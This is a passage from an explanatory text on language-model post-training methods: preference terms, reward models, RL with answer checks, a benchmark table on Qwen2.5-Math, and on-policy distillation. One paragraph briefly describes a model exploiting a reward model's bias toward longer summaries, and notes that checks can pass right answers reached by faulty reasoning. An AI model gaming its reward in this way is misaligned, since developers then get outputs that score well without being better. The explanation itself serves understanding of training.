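The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the response's typical probability per token. λ sets the strength of the added term. If P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1.5, and the added term is 0.916 before multiplying by λ. If the rejected response's P falls to 0.3, the term falls to 0.357.

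Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on long responses but also reduces the effect of small differences. Suppose two 200-token responses differ only in a date at the end, and the model learns to give the right date eight times the probability of the wrong one. The typical probability per token differs by only about 1% between the two responses. If that probability started at 0.5 for both, the eightfold preference lowers the added term only from 0.693 to about 0.683.

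### Training against a reward or a check

In RL, the reward model can apply these judgements to responses that no one has compared. The summarisation experiments showed that this can improve open-ended writing well beyond SFT, but the reward model also preferred longer summaries. RL trains the model towards whatever scores well, so the model will exploit such a bias unless the penalty for moving away from the SFT model prevents it. Developers can correct the reward model by collecting new comparisons of the model's latest responses, but this takes more human work.

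A checking program can't become biased toward long answers. But it can accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, and it doesn't help with tasks like writing a wedding speech. Training with one also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 99.2% of the time. Every answer then gets the group's average mark, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

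Wu et al. and Gu et al. both compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GRPO and DAPO are RL methods that sample groups of answers and check them during training. The two columns use different training data and slightly different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are fair. All figures are for mathematics.

| Method | Information beyond the demonstrations | Wu and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
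|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| SFT | None | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| DFT | None | 31.6% | 26.3% |
| Information gain | None | – | 31.5% |
| Rejection sampling | Checks of the model's own answers | 24.0% | – |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| GRPO | Checks during training | 32.0% | 28.0% |
| DAPO | Checks during training | – | 30.5% |
| DFT on the model's correct answers | Checks of the model's own answers | 35.4% | – |

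For rejection sampling, Wu and colleagues had the model write four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these answers did better than SFT on the dataset's solutions, and DFT on them did better still. Weighting tokens can therefore add to the gain from checking answers.

Surprisingly, methods with no new information come close to RL or beat it. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and mainly needed help using it reliably. RL might also have gained more than the other methods from larger groups or longer training. The table covers only one small model and one subject, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on letters or medical advice.

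The average also hides a loss of variety. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model solved 51.6% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. This fell to 42.3% after SFT and 49.0% after DFT, although DFT had raised the average score by almost ten points. It rose to 56.2% with GRPO and 58.6% with information gain.

### A teacher's judgement of every token

A right-or-wrong reward gives one number for a whole response. On-policy distillation provides much more detailed feedback. The student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes its own probabilities at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by reducing

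Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at t ‖ teacher's probabilities at t)

In the earlier example of the tip on a $48 bill, suppose that after "10% is $4." the student gives "80" and "60" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence at that position is 1.27 nats. At another position, the student gives "leave" 0.9 and "tip" 0.1, while the teacher gives each 0.5, and the divergence is 0.37 nats. The teacher's probabilities make the wrong figure count for more than the choice of verb, without a person labeling either.

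This also addresses exposure bias, because the teacher evaluates text the student wrote, including its mistakes. The method resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. Developers have to run the teacher on every response and read its probabilities, which rules out many commercial models because they return only text.

The student learns the teacher's errors, as it does when it trains on responses the teacher wrote. The teacher's feedback may also be poor after a strange passage that the teacher would never have written.

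Ordinary distillation applies the teacher's probabilities to a fixed dataset instead. In Xie and colleagues' maths tests, its results varied widely with the dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 25.8% with one dataset, where SFT scored 23.9%, and 47.4% with the other, where SFT scored 40.6%. On-policy training removes the mismatch between the training text and the student's own, but it loses the exposure to unfamiliar strategies that fixed demonstrations can provide. Gu and colleagues point out that a student that learns only from its own attempts may never encounter a strategy it rarely tries. The teacher can correct each step of a clumsy solution without ever showing the student a more elegant one.
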